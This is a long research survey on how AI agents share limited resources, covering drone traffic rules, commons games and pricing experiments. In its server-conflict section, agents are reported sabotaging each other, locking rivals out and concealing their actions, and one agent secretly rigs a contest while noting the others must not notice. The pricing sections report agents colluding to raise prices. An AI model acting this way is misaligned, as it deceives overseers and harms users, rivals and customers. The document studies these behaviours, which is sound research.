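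The US system has since moved to two priority levels. Lamprecht's *SDD v2.0 PRD*, an internal draft from the service provider DroneUp, lists the changes providers had to make by March 6, 2026. A high-priority flight may overlap a low-priority one, even if the low-priority drone is already in the air. The software then alerts the affected operator, and the pilot keeps control of the drone. Operators who want high priority must justify it to a committee. Lamprecht notes that partners had asked for a way to track the effect of high-priority flights, but there was no updated monthly report template for this.

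Priority levels do not settle a dispute between two flights with the same level. NASA has tested a case in which two public safety agencies wanted the same airspace at once, according to *NASA Explores Airspace Prioritization for Public Safety Drone Operations* (McNabb, 2026). NASA's researchers have not decided how many levels the system needs. Too few would make it inflexible, and too many would make it hard to manage.

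### The FAA's role and its unfinished rules

The FAA approves the services that exchange plans, but does not direct the flights. According to the FAA's *Unmanned Aircraft System Traffic Management (UTM)*, a provider has to sign the industry's agreement, pass the automated tests and submit its safety case. If the FAA is satisfied, it issues a letter of acceptance. Operators can then cite the service as protection against drone-to-drone collisions when they apply for a waiver or exemption to fly beyond visual line of sight. They still need a separate way to avoid crewed aircraft.

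Zipline and Wing received the first letters in July 2024, and DroneUp and ANRA Technologies followed in October. Twelve providers had joined the agreement by June 2025, according to *Unmanned Aircraft System (UAS) Traffic Management (UTM) Activities in the United States* (2025), a paper the United States presented to ICAO, the UN's aviation agency. The signatories sit on the committees that oversee the agreement, while the FAA and NASA attend as observers. Under this federated governance, a company's rivals may judge its request for high priority.

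General rules may soon replace the individual waivers. The FAA published its proposal, known as Part 108, on August 7, 2025, and the law gives it until December 7, 2026 to issue the final version. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on December 3 that the White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final text since July 10. According to CANSO's article, the FAA is considering whether to require drones to coordinate their plans over populated areas, which would make the companies' voluntary arrangement mandatory.

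Part 108 would also require some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones. The FAA reopened public comment on that provision in January 2026. The same proposal contains Part 146, under which the FAA would certify providers of automated data services, including the exchange of flight plans. Part 146 is not final either, so providers still depend on letters of acceptance.

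## AI agents drawing on a limited resource

Delivery companies keep their drones apart because their software exchanges plans and follows common rules, but many agents that share a resource will have no shared plans or common rules. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online service that many people's AI assistants use at once and that can answer only so many requests at a time. An assistant that sends more requests gets more done for its user, but if most assistants do this, the service slows down for everyone. The assistants are anonymous to one another and cannot negotiate. In a similar case, AI crawlers competing to download training data have already sent some small code-hosting websites so much traffic that they went down.

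Researchers have put language models in simplified versions of this problem. In some, the capacity resets every round, as with a charging point that is free again once a car leaves. In others, the resource regrows from what is left, like fish in a lake, so overuse today leaves less for tomorrow.

### Seven agents and too few slots

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) had seven agents compete for between one and six slots. Each agent used a language model small enough to run on a device such as a car or a hospital monitor. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia and OPT families and had between 124 million and 410 million parameters.

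In each of 500 rounds, every agent either tried to get a slot or held back. If there were enough slots for everyone who tried, the agents that tried scored +1 and the others scored −1. If too many tried, the system overloaded and the scores were reversed.

Each model received a list of how many agents had tried in recent rounds, such as "3, 1, 2, 4", and predicted the next number without reasoning about the game in words. Johnson's program turned this prediction into a probability that demand would stay within capacity. The agent's disposition then determined how it used that probability. If the probability was 70%, a pure follower tried 70% of the time and a pure contrarian 30% of the time. An agent halfway between them tried half the time, whatever the probability.

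Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | Agents adjust their dispositions after good and bad results | Agents sense and join groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None in practice (a weighted coin) | No | No |
| 2 | Identical | Yes | No |
| 3 | Different | No | No |
| 4 | Different | Yes | No |
| 5 | Different | Yes | Yes |

Level 1 is the baseline. Each agent flips a coin that comes up "try" with a probability equal to the number of slots divided by the number of agents. With two slots and seven agents, this is 2/7, so on average exactly two agents try. The system overloads when three or more do, and the chance of that follows from the chances of smaller numbers:

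- No agent tries: (5/7)⁷ ≈ 0.095
- One agent tries: 7 × (2/7) × (5/7)⁶ ≈ 0.266
- Two agents try: 21 × (2/7)² × (5/7)⁵ ≈ 0.319

These add up to 0.68, so the baseline overloads in about 32% of rounds.

When slots were scarce, level 1 overloaded least often and level 2 most often. With four or more slots, levels 4 and 5 did best, and their overloads almost disappeared as slots became plentiful. The ranking changed when there were about half as many slots as agents, and Johnson found roughly the same ratio with 11 and 15 agents.

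This happened because learning pushed the agents into blocs. At level 5 they usually ended up as three followers, three contrarians and one agent on its own. When the forecast pointed to an overload, the followers held back and the contrarians all tried for a slot at once. One or two slots are too few for the three contrarians. Three slots are enough for them but not for the lone agent as well, and four slots are enough for all four agents.

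With a single slot, level 5 overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, yet its followers won 84.2% of the time. An agent that holds back during an overload also counts as a winner, so the followers must have won mostly by staying away. Johnson presents this as individuals profiting while the system fails, but a hospital monitor that needs to send an alert gains nothing from winning by staying away.

### How much the baseline depends on information

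Johnson recommends that seven electric cars in a city run identical, simple firmware if there are two charging stations, and different models that learn if there are five. The advice about scarcity depends on the coin, which Johnson set to the exact ratio of slots to agents. The agents never saw either number, and capacity affected them only through their scores and the program that converted their forecasts.

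Real cars would need someone to tell them the ratio of stations to cars and update it as cars came and went. If the firmware were set for four cars when there were seven, each would try half the time, and the two stations would overload in 77% of rounds, compared with 32% if the count were correct.

The coin also serves a different goal from the one the agents are rewarded for. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) shows this for three agents and one slot. If each agent tries a third of the time, the system overloads in 26% of rounds. But the expected number of winners is highest when each tries half the time, and the system then overloads in 50% of rounds. Agents that learn what the scoring rewards will therefore overload the system more often than the coin does, even if they learn perfectly.

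Missing information cannot be the whole explanation for the failure. In their own experiments, Mori and Johnson told the agents both the capacity and the number of players, and the agents still overloaded the resource more often than if they had decided by coin flip. The experiments also used larger commercial models, although these are now well behind the best. With four agents and two slots, coin flips would cause an overload in 31% of rounds. A group of smaller models (GPT-3.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) overloaded the resource in 53.8% of rounds, and a group of larger ones (GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did so in 72.5%.

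The evidence that larger models do worse is weaker because, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge, the runs may also have differed in the agents' assigned personalities and in how randomness was added. Personality had a bigger effect than size. Three large-model agents competing for one slot overloaded it in 25% of rounds when their prompts described them as cautious and in 89% when the prompts described them as optimistic.

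The 72.5% figure is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. With two slots, an overload requires at least three of the four agents to try for one. If the system overloaded in 72.5% of rounds, the average agent must therefore have tried during an overload in at least 54% of rounds. But Mori and Johnson place 19 of the 20 agents from their four-agent experiments with large models in a category whose members did so in only 21% of rounds on average.

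### Whether sameness or diversity causes overloads

Anthropic's job-queue test, described in the first section, ended in a much larger overload, when the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Anthropic attributes such failures to agents' tendency to act alike, which makes a bad decision by one likely to be repeated by the others. This seems to contradict Johnson, who concludes that diversity among models increases overload when slots are scarce.

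Most of the contradiction disappears when the levels are compared one change at a time. Johnson's conclusion about diversity is based on level 3 doing worse than level 1. But two things change between those levels. The models are different, and their forecasts replace a coin that was already set to the right ratio. Levels 2 and 4 are a better comparison because the agents learn in both and only the models differ. Under scarcity, the identical models did worse. All seven could move together, whereas different models split into smaller blocs. Johnson's results therefore suggest that diversity reduces overload among agents that learn.

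The coin does better still because each flip is independent. Mori and Johnson give a formula for what happens when choices are correlated. If *N* agents each try with probability *p*, and any two agents' choices have correlation *ρ*, the variance of demand is

*Np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*].

With seven agents and two slots, the variance in demand is 1.43 if the agents choose independently. A correlation of just 0.2 between their choices raises it to 3.14, though average demand is still two. Identical agents are safe if their choices are independent, like separate coin flips, but identical models given the same history may all make the same choice.

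The job queue is weak evidence for Anthropic's explanation because Anthropic did not report a run with different models. If asking more often helps agents get one of a few places, they have a reason to do so whichever model they use.

Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026), in *Crowded at the Frontier*, tested the effect of similarity between agents more directly. Eleven agents repeatedly chose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side won. Some agents used Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest used the weaker Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

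An example with 100 agents illustrates the theory behind the test. Suppose 75 weaker agents each choose side A 60% of the time, so on average 15 more of them choose A than B. A stronger model detects this imbalance and chooses B 80% of the time. If the other 25 agents use the stronger model, on average 15 more of them choose B than A, and the two sides balance. If more than 25 agents use it, B becomes the crowded side and the stronger model starts to lose.

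In this small pilot with one pair of models, a single Pro agent had a slight, noisy advantage over the Flash-Lite agents. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six did worse than the Flash-Lite agents. A simulated rule that did not account for the crowd produced the same reversal, so the Pro agents may have moved together without working out what the others would do. Chong and colleagues also gave each agent a private random number it could use to break the pattern, but few choices followed the number.

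A company may therefore gain from renting the best model only while few of its rivals rent it too. Agents that reason alike can also leave capacity unused. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes agents that shared one model and one congestion forecast and avoided the road that had room.

Some newer models handle these situations better. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash and of GPT-5.6 Luna did better than the game-theoretic benchmark in nearly all the two-player games. Games that reward players for making different choices were still the hardest type overall.

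### A stock that regrows

An overloaded charging station is as good as new the next day, but an overfished lake is not. A common model of regrowth is the logistic rule:

regrowth = *r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*K*).

*S* is the current stock, *K* is the largest stock the resource can sustain, and *r* is the growth rate. Regrowth is small when the stock is low, because little is left to grow, or close to *K*, because there is little room for more. It peaks when the stock is half of *K*.

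Suppose the capacity is 100 units and the growth rate is 0.4. At a stock of 50, regrowth is 0.4 × 50 × 0.5 = 10 units per round. At 25 or 75, it is 7.5. Now suppose four agents each need 3 units per round, so they take 12 in total. Starting from 50, the stock falls by 2 in the first round. But a smaller stock regrows more slowly, so the stock falls faster each round. After ten rounds it is at 24, and in the fourteenth the agents take everything that is left.

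If each agent had taken 2.5 units instead, the stock would have stayed at 50 indefinitely. By the seventeenth round, each would have received more in total than it got by taking 3 until the stock ran out. In the early rounds, an agent that looks only at the current stock has little warning, because plenty is left and the decline is only a few percent.

### Draining an energy reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used this rule in a test with four agents that shared an energy reserve. Each agent managed a simulated electricity user with a surplus by day and a shortage at night.

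By day, an agent divided its surplus between its own battery and the reserve. At night, it could switch off some demand before using its battery and asking the reserve for the rest. If the agents asked for more than the reserve held, each received the same fraction of its request and had to get the remainder from the public grid.

Each agent had instructions to keep its own service running for as long as possible. The prompt included a warning that heavy use could reduce what the whole group could draw later, but no instruction to preserve the reserve. The agents could see the reserve's current level but could not communicate or see how much the others took.

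The reserve could hold 60 kilowatt-hours and started with 30. After using its own surplus, each agent still needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours per round, or 11 for the group. The researchers kept this demand fixed and changed only the growth rate. The demand ratio is the group's demand divided by peak regrowth, so a ratio above 1 means the reserve cannot replace everything the agents want to use.

The table gives the average shortfall below the level at which the reserve regrows fastest. Zero means the reserve never ended a night below that level.

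| Model | Demand ratio 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 0% | 13.2% | 39.4% |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0% | 0.5% | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| Grok-4.3 | 0% | 0% | 35.5% | 57.6% |

All three model families preserved the reserve when regrowth could cover demand and depleted it when regrowth could not. At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs. At least 93% of the energy that the agents had to take from the grid came in the last 12 of each run's 24 rounds, so the same agents that drained the reserve later went without it.

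Even at a ratio above 1, the agents could have avoided this by switching off more demand, contributing more of their surplus or asking for less. A higher reasoning setting cut Gemini's shortfall at a ratio of 1.2 from 45.5% to 10.2%, but did not improve GPT's or Grok's.

### Would self-interest have preserved the reserve?

The researchers calculated two benchmarks to find out what better decisions would have looked like. In one, a planner chose a common policy to get the best service for the whole group. In the other, each agent chose the policy that was best for itself, given what the others did.

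The answers depend on how much weight a decision-maker gives to later rounds. If each round counts 95% as much as the one before, service ten rounds ahead counts about 60% as much as service now. At that weight, both the planner and the self-interested agents preserved the reserve, so self-interest would have been enough to protect it. At 90%, service ten rounds ahead counts 35% as much, and the self-interested agents drained the reserve about as badly as the language models did.

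The self-interested agents in the benchmark held back because draining the reserve would have reduced their own supply later. They followed fixed policies and could not retaliate, whereas cooperation in the first section's repeated prisoner's dilemma depended on the threat of retaliation.

The benchmark is only approximate, however, because the search for it could stop while an agent might still gain about 5% by changing its policy, and it covered only policies that used the same fractions in every round. The benchmark also does not show that the models gave too little weight to the future. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that limited planning, a poor grasp of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could all produce the same pattern. An agent that expects the others to empty the reserve has little reason to save any of it, even if it values future gains highly.

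### Fishing with and without a conversation

The energy study builds on GovSim, a simulation that *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used to test 15 language models. In its best-known scenario, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit, so each agent can catch 10 tons a month indefinitely. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses for good.

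Each month, the agents privately chose how much to catch, then saw what everyone had taken and could talk. GPT-4o did best, but its groups lasted the full 12 months in only 53.3% of runs across the fishing scenario and two similar ones. With most models, no group lasted that long. Communication reduced overuse by 21%. When a newcomer whose only goal was its own profit joined, the share of GPT-4o groups that survived fell to 33.3%.

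Many of the failures seem to have come more from poor foresight than from greed. Piatti and colleagues improved survival by having agents consider what would happen if everyone took more than a sustainable amount. In *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), by Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, adding this to the prompt increased GPT-4o-mini's survival time from one month to all 12. The addition gave the agents part of the calculation without changing their goals.

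In the main GovSim tests and in the energy study, every agent in a run was a copy of the same model, so neither shows what happens when different owners choose different models and write their own instructions.

### Groups with different models

Curvo and colleagues took a step towards this by mixing models in the fishing scenario. DeepSeek-V3 managed the lake well on its own, while the fish stock collapsed at once under GPT-4o-mini.

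| DeepSeek-V3 agents | GPT-4o-mini agents | Average months survived, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 6.3 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 0 | 5 | 1 |

Conversation kept the fish stock from collapsing when a large majority of the agents were careful. In one exchange, after a GPT-4o-mini agent had caught 20 tons, a DeepSeek agent suggested a limit of 10 tons for everyone. The GPT-4o-mini agent agreed to keep to it if the others did. But the agents could not talk until after the first catch, and with three or more GPT-4o-mini agents in the group, too few fish were usually left by then.

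A majority of careful agents was not always enough either. GPT-4-turbo also managed the lake perfectly on its own, but four copies of it lasted only 3.7 months on average when grouped with one GPT-4o-mini agent. These results come from a handful of runs with each mixture.

*OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with no conversation between agents. Five agents picked apples in an orchard where apples regrew faster if more were left nearby. The agents played five trials on the same map, using notes to carry over what they had learned. No team of identical models kept the orchard alive for a whole trial. Claude Opus 5.5 kept it alive much longer than the other models did because it waited for apples to regrow. Its agents waited less in later trials, after noticing that the other agents, also copies of Opus 5.5, often stripped the trees anyway.

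The researchers then put one Claude Opus 5.5 agent in a group with Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and GPT-6 Sol. This mixed group emptied the orchard as fast as groups that used only one of the other four models. Claude soon stopped holding back, writing in one of its notes that "Apples held back mostly go to others".

Claude behaved differently in a related game, where apples grew only if someone cleaned a river. It kept cleaning even though two of the other models almost stopped. The mixed group collected more apples than any single-model team except Claude's. But Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

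The difference between the two games makes sense because cleaning adds something even if nobody else helps, whereas four other agents can eat every apple that one agent saves. Guo and colleagues used only three randomly generated versions of each game, so the ranking of models could change with more. But in the orchard, the result depended on how many agents held back, and mixing models did not help in itself.

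Owners also influence how their agents use a shared resource through the instructions they choose. In a study by Willis and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini were prompted to write either group-minded or selfish strategies for public-goods and shared-resource games. The researchers then simulated 512 users who started with different models and attitudes and tended to copy users whose assistants had earned more. When the assistants played in larger groups, this copying was enough to make selfish strategies dominate and leave everyone with poor results, even if no user wanted that outcome.

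### Three incompatible tasks on one server

Agents cannot resolve every conflict over a resource by using less of it, because some resources cannot be divided. In another of Anthropic's tests, three copies of the same model had to rewrite the same program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. They started with no information about one another. The server could not run all three versions in the same place, so at most one agent could complete its task.

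With every model tested, the agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, shut one another out of the server and disguised what they were doing. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each up to four hours long, and sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Withdrawal:** all but one agent gave up.
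- **Truce:** all the agents agreed on a way to stop.
- **No settlement:** the conflict was still going when time ran out.

Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended by force or were never resolved, with dozens still unresolved after four hours. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

The share of runs that ended in a truce overstates how peaceful the newest model was. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent won by locking the others out, then later undid this and made peace. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also use force more quickly.

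In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a person to decide. That works if all three agents answer to the same person. Agents with different owners would need someone whose decision all the owners accept. The section on rules and mechanisms discusses ways to provide this.

Three Mythos 5 agents decided among themselves who would use the server by holding a contest to see which programming language gave the fastest program. The agent working in Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favor Rust, and reminded itself not to let the others notice. Rust won, and the other two agents gave up the tasks their users had set them. If the three had worked for different companies, two of those companies would have lost the server in a contest they had never agreed to, under rules the winner had helped choose.

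## Pricing agents that stop competing

Agents that set prices for rival shops face the same prisoner's dilemma as the companies on the computing cluster, but customers pay higher prices when these agents cooperate. Most evidence about AI agents comes from simulated markets, where researchers can calculate what prices would have been under competition.

### How the experiments work

Many of these experiments use a market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, a 2020 study of learning algorithms by Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues. Each seller has one product, which costs $1 a unit to supply. In every round, all the sellers set their prices at the same moment, and a formula divides the customers among them. With 100 potential customers, a seller that charges *p* sells

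100 × *w* / (1 + the sum of every seller's *w*), where *w* = e^(8 − 4*p*).

The 1 in the formula stands for the option of buying nothing. A cheaper seller attracts more customers, but not all of them, because the products differ slightly. Each agent usually sees everyone's past prices and its own sales and profits, but not the formula.

Researchers compare the agents' prices with a competitive price and a monopoly price. With two sellers, the competitive price is $1.47. When both charge it, neither could earn more in the current round by changing its own price. The monopoly price is $1.93, which is what a single company would charge if it owned both sellers.

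| Seller A's price | Seller B's price | A's profit per round | B's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| $1.93 | $1.93 | 33.7 | 33.7 |
| $1.66 | $1.93 | 41.3 | 19.8 |

Suppose both sellers charge $1.93. A's most profitable cut is to $1.66, which earns it an extra 7.6 in that round. But if B responds by charging $1.47 from then on, A's best reply is also $1.47, and A earns 11.4 less in every later round than if it had stayed at $1.93.

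Whether A gains by cutting its price depends on *d*, the weight it gives each round relative to the one before. Keeping the price at $1.93 is worth 33.7/(1 − *d*), and cutting it is worth 41.3 + 22.3*d*/(1 − *d*). The two are equal when *d* is 7.6/19.0, or 0.4. Above that, the threat of a price war makes cutting the price less profitable than keeping it. At 0.95, a common setting in these experiments, keeping the high price is worth 674 to A and cutting it is worth 465.

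A price war can deter the cut even if it lasts only one round. One round at $1.47 costs A 11.4, which is enough if *d* is at least two-thirds.

B also has to notice the cut. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the required patience in a simplified model with permanent price wars:

minimum *d* = *G* / (*G* + *ρL*).

*G* is the one-round gain from cutting, *L* is the loss in each round of the price war, and *ρ* is the probability that the rival detects the cut. With the numbers above, the minimum is 0.4 if B detects every cut and 0.73 if it detects only one in four.

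### From learning algorithms to language models

Calvano and colleagues tested pairs of pricing algorithms that used Q-learning, which keeps a score for each price in each situation and updates the scores by trial and error. The algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive benchmark without communicating. If one cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. But a company would struggle to use such an algorithm in a real shop, because it takes a very long time to train and competitors can exploit it.

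Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the same market for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion or saying that the rival was software. The agents could not communicate, but each kept its own notes from one round to the next. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive benchmark.

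How high prices went depended on harmless-looking wording in the prompts. One prompt included an instruction not to do anything to undermine profitability, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The other included a statement that a seller usually sells more by pricing below its competitor, and prices averaged $1.69, about halfway between the two benchmarks. The latest version of the study, from August 2026, reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort.

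Fish and colleagues also tested whether trying to avoid a price war kept the agents' prices up. They returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it set its next price. Prices rose by about four cents on average, and a sentence about undercutting lowered them by about as much. The agents' plans therefore influenced their prices, but four cents is small compared with the 45-cent gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so avoiding price wars probably explains only part of the increase.

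*How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) also found high prices in markets where the products do not differ and the cheapest seller gets every customer. A seller in such a market could take its rival's entire business by charging a cent less.

Anthropic's tests had three to eight agents acting as sellers, all with the same wholesale cost. When the agents had a private channel, they started colluding almost at once. One wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny on a public listings board. Anthropic counts this as collusion too, but matching alone is weak evidence. Sellers with identical costs would also charge the same price if they competed as hard as possible, so judging whether they colluded requires knowing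 how far the price was above cost.

Companies may also let software improve their agents' prompts. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026), a language model read the records of simulated two-seller markets and rewrote the sellers' instructions to increase profit. After three rewrites, prices were steadier and each seller's profit was closer to the monopoly level, although total profit had hardly changed. The new instructions had a similar effect in markets the language model had not seen.

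However, Tian's optimiser read both sellers' records and gave both the same instructions. Two independent rivals could not normally do this, but a vendor serving both could. The result is therefore better evidence about competitors that share a vendor than about companies that each improve their own agent.

### Patience, information and the number of sellers

Keppo and colleagues changed one feature of the market at a time. Their main agents used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The researchers told patient agents to weight each round 95% as much as the one before, and told short-sighted agents to ignore the future. They ran each pairing ten times, for up to 1,000 rounds per run.

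| Two sellers | Average price | Rise above $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% |
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% |
| Both patient, but only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| Patient language model and a trained Q-learner that has stopped learning | $1.51 | 2% |
| Patient language model and a Q-learner that is still learning | $1.58 | 8% |
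| Patient models of different sizes (32 and 14 billion parameters) | $1.78 | 21% |

The pairs with a Q-learner never settled, so their figures are the lower of the two prices in the last round. This makes them look somewhat more competitive than the others.

Differences in patience and information weakened collusion, as the formula predicts, but did not end it. In theory, one short-sighted seller is enough to bring prices down to the benchmark, because it will undercut the others regardless of any threat of retaliation. Yet prices stayed 10% above the benchmark, so something other than fear of retaliation must have held them up.

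Adding sellers had a less regular effect. Keppo and colleagues report price rises of 36% with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. But they measured all of these against $1.47, which is the competitive benchmark for two sellers. More sellers compete harder, so the benchmark should fall. The market's formula gives these corrected figures:

| Sellers | Average price | Competitive benchmark | Monopoly price | Corrected rise |
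|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.93 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 15% |

A group of three sellers reached the monopoly price. Four sellers charged about as much above their benchmark as two did. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but all stayed well above their benchmark. The figure for five is the lowest of their final prices, so their average was probably higher.

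The larger groups seem to have had trouble finding a common price. Two sellers took 195 rounds on average to settle, three took 208 and four took 542. Impatience is probably not the reason, because these agents had instructions to use a patience level of 0.95. In the worked example, sustaining the monopoly price requires only 0.4 with two sellers, about 0.56 with four and 0.62 with five.

Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the two-seller tests with GPT-5-mini, in five runs each. Two patient agents settled at $2.31, far above the monopoly price. Pairing a patient agent with a short-sighted one lowered the price to $2.00, which the researchers count as weaker collusion. Customers paid less, but the sellers probably earned more, because $2.00 is closer to the most profitable price. If both sellers charge $2.31, each makes a profit of about 24 per round, compared with 33 at $2.00.

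Telling the agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, had a much larger effect. With this instruction, two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged $1.04, barely above cost and well below the competitive benchmark. Companies might not add such an instruction, since it would cost them nearly all their profit.

### Markets with different companies' models

None of those pairings combined language models from different developers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested such combinations with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four companies: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning off or at its lowest setting. Each combination ran 20 times for 200 rounds, without communication between sellers.

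The collusion index in the table is 0% when the sellers earn the competitive profit and 100% when they earn the monopoly profit. For four sellers, the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05.

| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index |
|---|---|---|
| 4 Claude | $1.91 | 79% |
| 4 Gemini | $2.29 | 72% |
| 4 DeepSeek | $1.51 | 24% |
| 4 GPT | $2.62 | −15% |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | $2.08 | 92% |
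| 2 Gemini, 2 DeepSeek | $1.82 | 73% |
| 2 Claude, 2 DeepSeek | $1.56 | 33% |
| 1 of each | $1.41 | 2% |

GPT's score was negative because, in most runs, its agents' prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that many customers stopped buying, not because the agents competed.

Mixing models had no consistent effect. The most collusive market combined Gemini and Claude, and adding Gemini to a DeepSeek market raised prices. Lee traces this to the agents' opening prices, which were $3.00 for every Gemini agent and $2.50 for every Claude agent. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models nearly stopped adjusting them, so a market that started higher tended to stay higher. When Claude and DeepSeek were combined, prices fell further before the agents stopped adjusting them.

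The market with one of each model was close to competitive on average, but this may be due to GPT's erratic pricing and not to variety in general. GPT's constant small price changes kept other agents from settling. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers reached a stable price, compared with 102 of 120 without them. Pairs of Claude and GPT sellers also had a collusion index near zero. The individual comparisons are uncertain too, because no mixture differed significantly from the single-model markets on Lee's main test after correction for the number of comparisons.

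Mixing different models did change who profited. When Gemini shared a market with DeepSeek, it charged $1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged $1.79. Because they charged six cents less, the DeepSeek sellers had a collusion index of 87%, compared with 59% for Gemini. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Gemini kept prices up, and sellers that priced just below it earned more of the profit. After round 30, Gemini agents lowered their prices only 22% of the time when a rival had just undercut them.

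Fish and colleagues found a similar split between two GPT-4 agents with different prompts. The agent reminded about undercutting charged less and earned more. A company may therefore do best with an agent that follows a high price set by another company's agent. This makes it harder to assign blame, a problem the next section discusses for real pricing software.

The studies by Lee and by Keppo and colleagues conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Collusion weakened most when sellers had different goals or information, or when one of them used a different kind of algorithm. When sellers had the same goals and information but used different language models, prices sometimes fell, sometimes rose and sometimes hardly moved. Using different models is therefore not a reliable safeguard against collusion, and in several of Lee's markets it mainly changed which seller gained.

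Replacing an agent after collusion has begun is not a remedy either. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) ran five markets with two GPT-6-Luna agents each, and three became collusive. It then continued each of those three for ten more rounds from the same saved point, with neither, one or both agents replaced. Prices stayed in the collusive range in all 30 rounds with the original agents, in 9 with one new agent, and in 1 with two. But the new agents started near the highest price their prompt mentioned, so prices left the collusive range by rising above it.

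### Would anyone punish a price cut?

Researchers disagree about whether to call all of this collusion. Fish and colleagues use a broad definition, under which learning algorithms collude if they produce prices above the competitive level without being designed to. Many economists also require a system of rewards and punishments that gives each seller a reason to keep its price high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* avoids the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning. American law has traditionally focused on secret deals. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) gives the example of two merchants who meet in a tavern to plan a price rise, but algorithms can raise prices without any such meeting.

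High prices alone don't show that agents have stopped competing, because agents may charge them by mistake. In four of Lee's 20 all-Gemini markets, every seller stayed at its opening price of $3.00 and earned less than half the competitive profit. The agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, but under the market's formula, any one of them could have earned about 16 times as much in the next round by cutting its price to $1.80.

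In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) test directly for punishment. They copy a running market, including the agents' histories and notes, and force one seller in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one round. They leave the original market alone and compare the rival's next prices in the two versions. Both versions use the same random numbers as far as the software allows, so any systematic difference comes from the cut.

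For example, suppose both sellers charge $1.81 and the forced cut takes one of them to $1.63. If the rival then charges $1.63 in the copy but $1.81 in the original, it has followed 100% of the cut. Some response is normal even without punishment, because one seller's cut lowers the other's most profitable price. A seller that maximizes only its current-round profit would follow between 29% and 44% of the cut. Tran and Yu count a response as enforcement only if it is larger than that and the cut is unprofitable.

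Q-learners passed this test. They responded to a price cut with one 130% as large, which made the original cut unprofitable. Of nine language-model pricing agents that were prompted but not specially trained, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched them in full, but reached cartel-like prices in just two of eight sessions. Several of the other models charged high prices, but these did not rise in proportion when the researchers multiplied every price and cost by ten. This suggests that the models were anchored to particular numbers rather than following a strategy.

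These results weaken some of the earlier evidence. Fish and colleagues had found that an agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price and took this as a sign of rewards and punishments. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in an agent that had no reason to punish anyone, because it was told to care only about the current round. Agents' notes are also weak evidence of punishment, because most models that wrote about price wars never started one.

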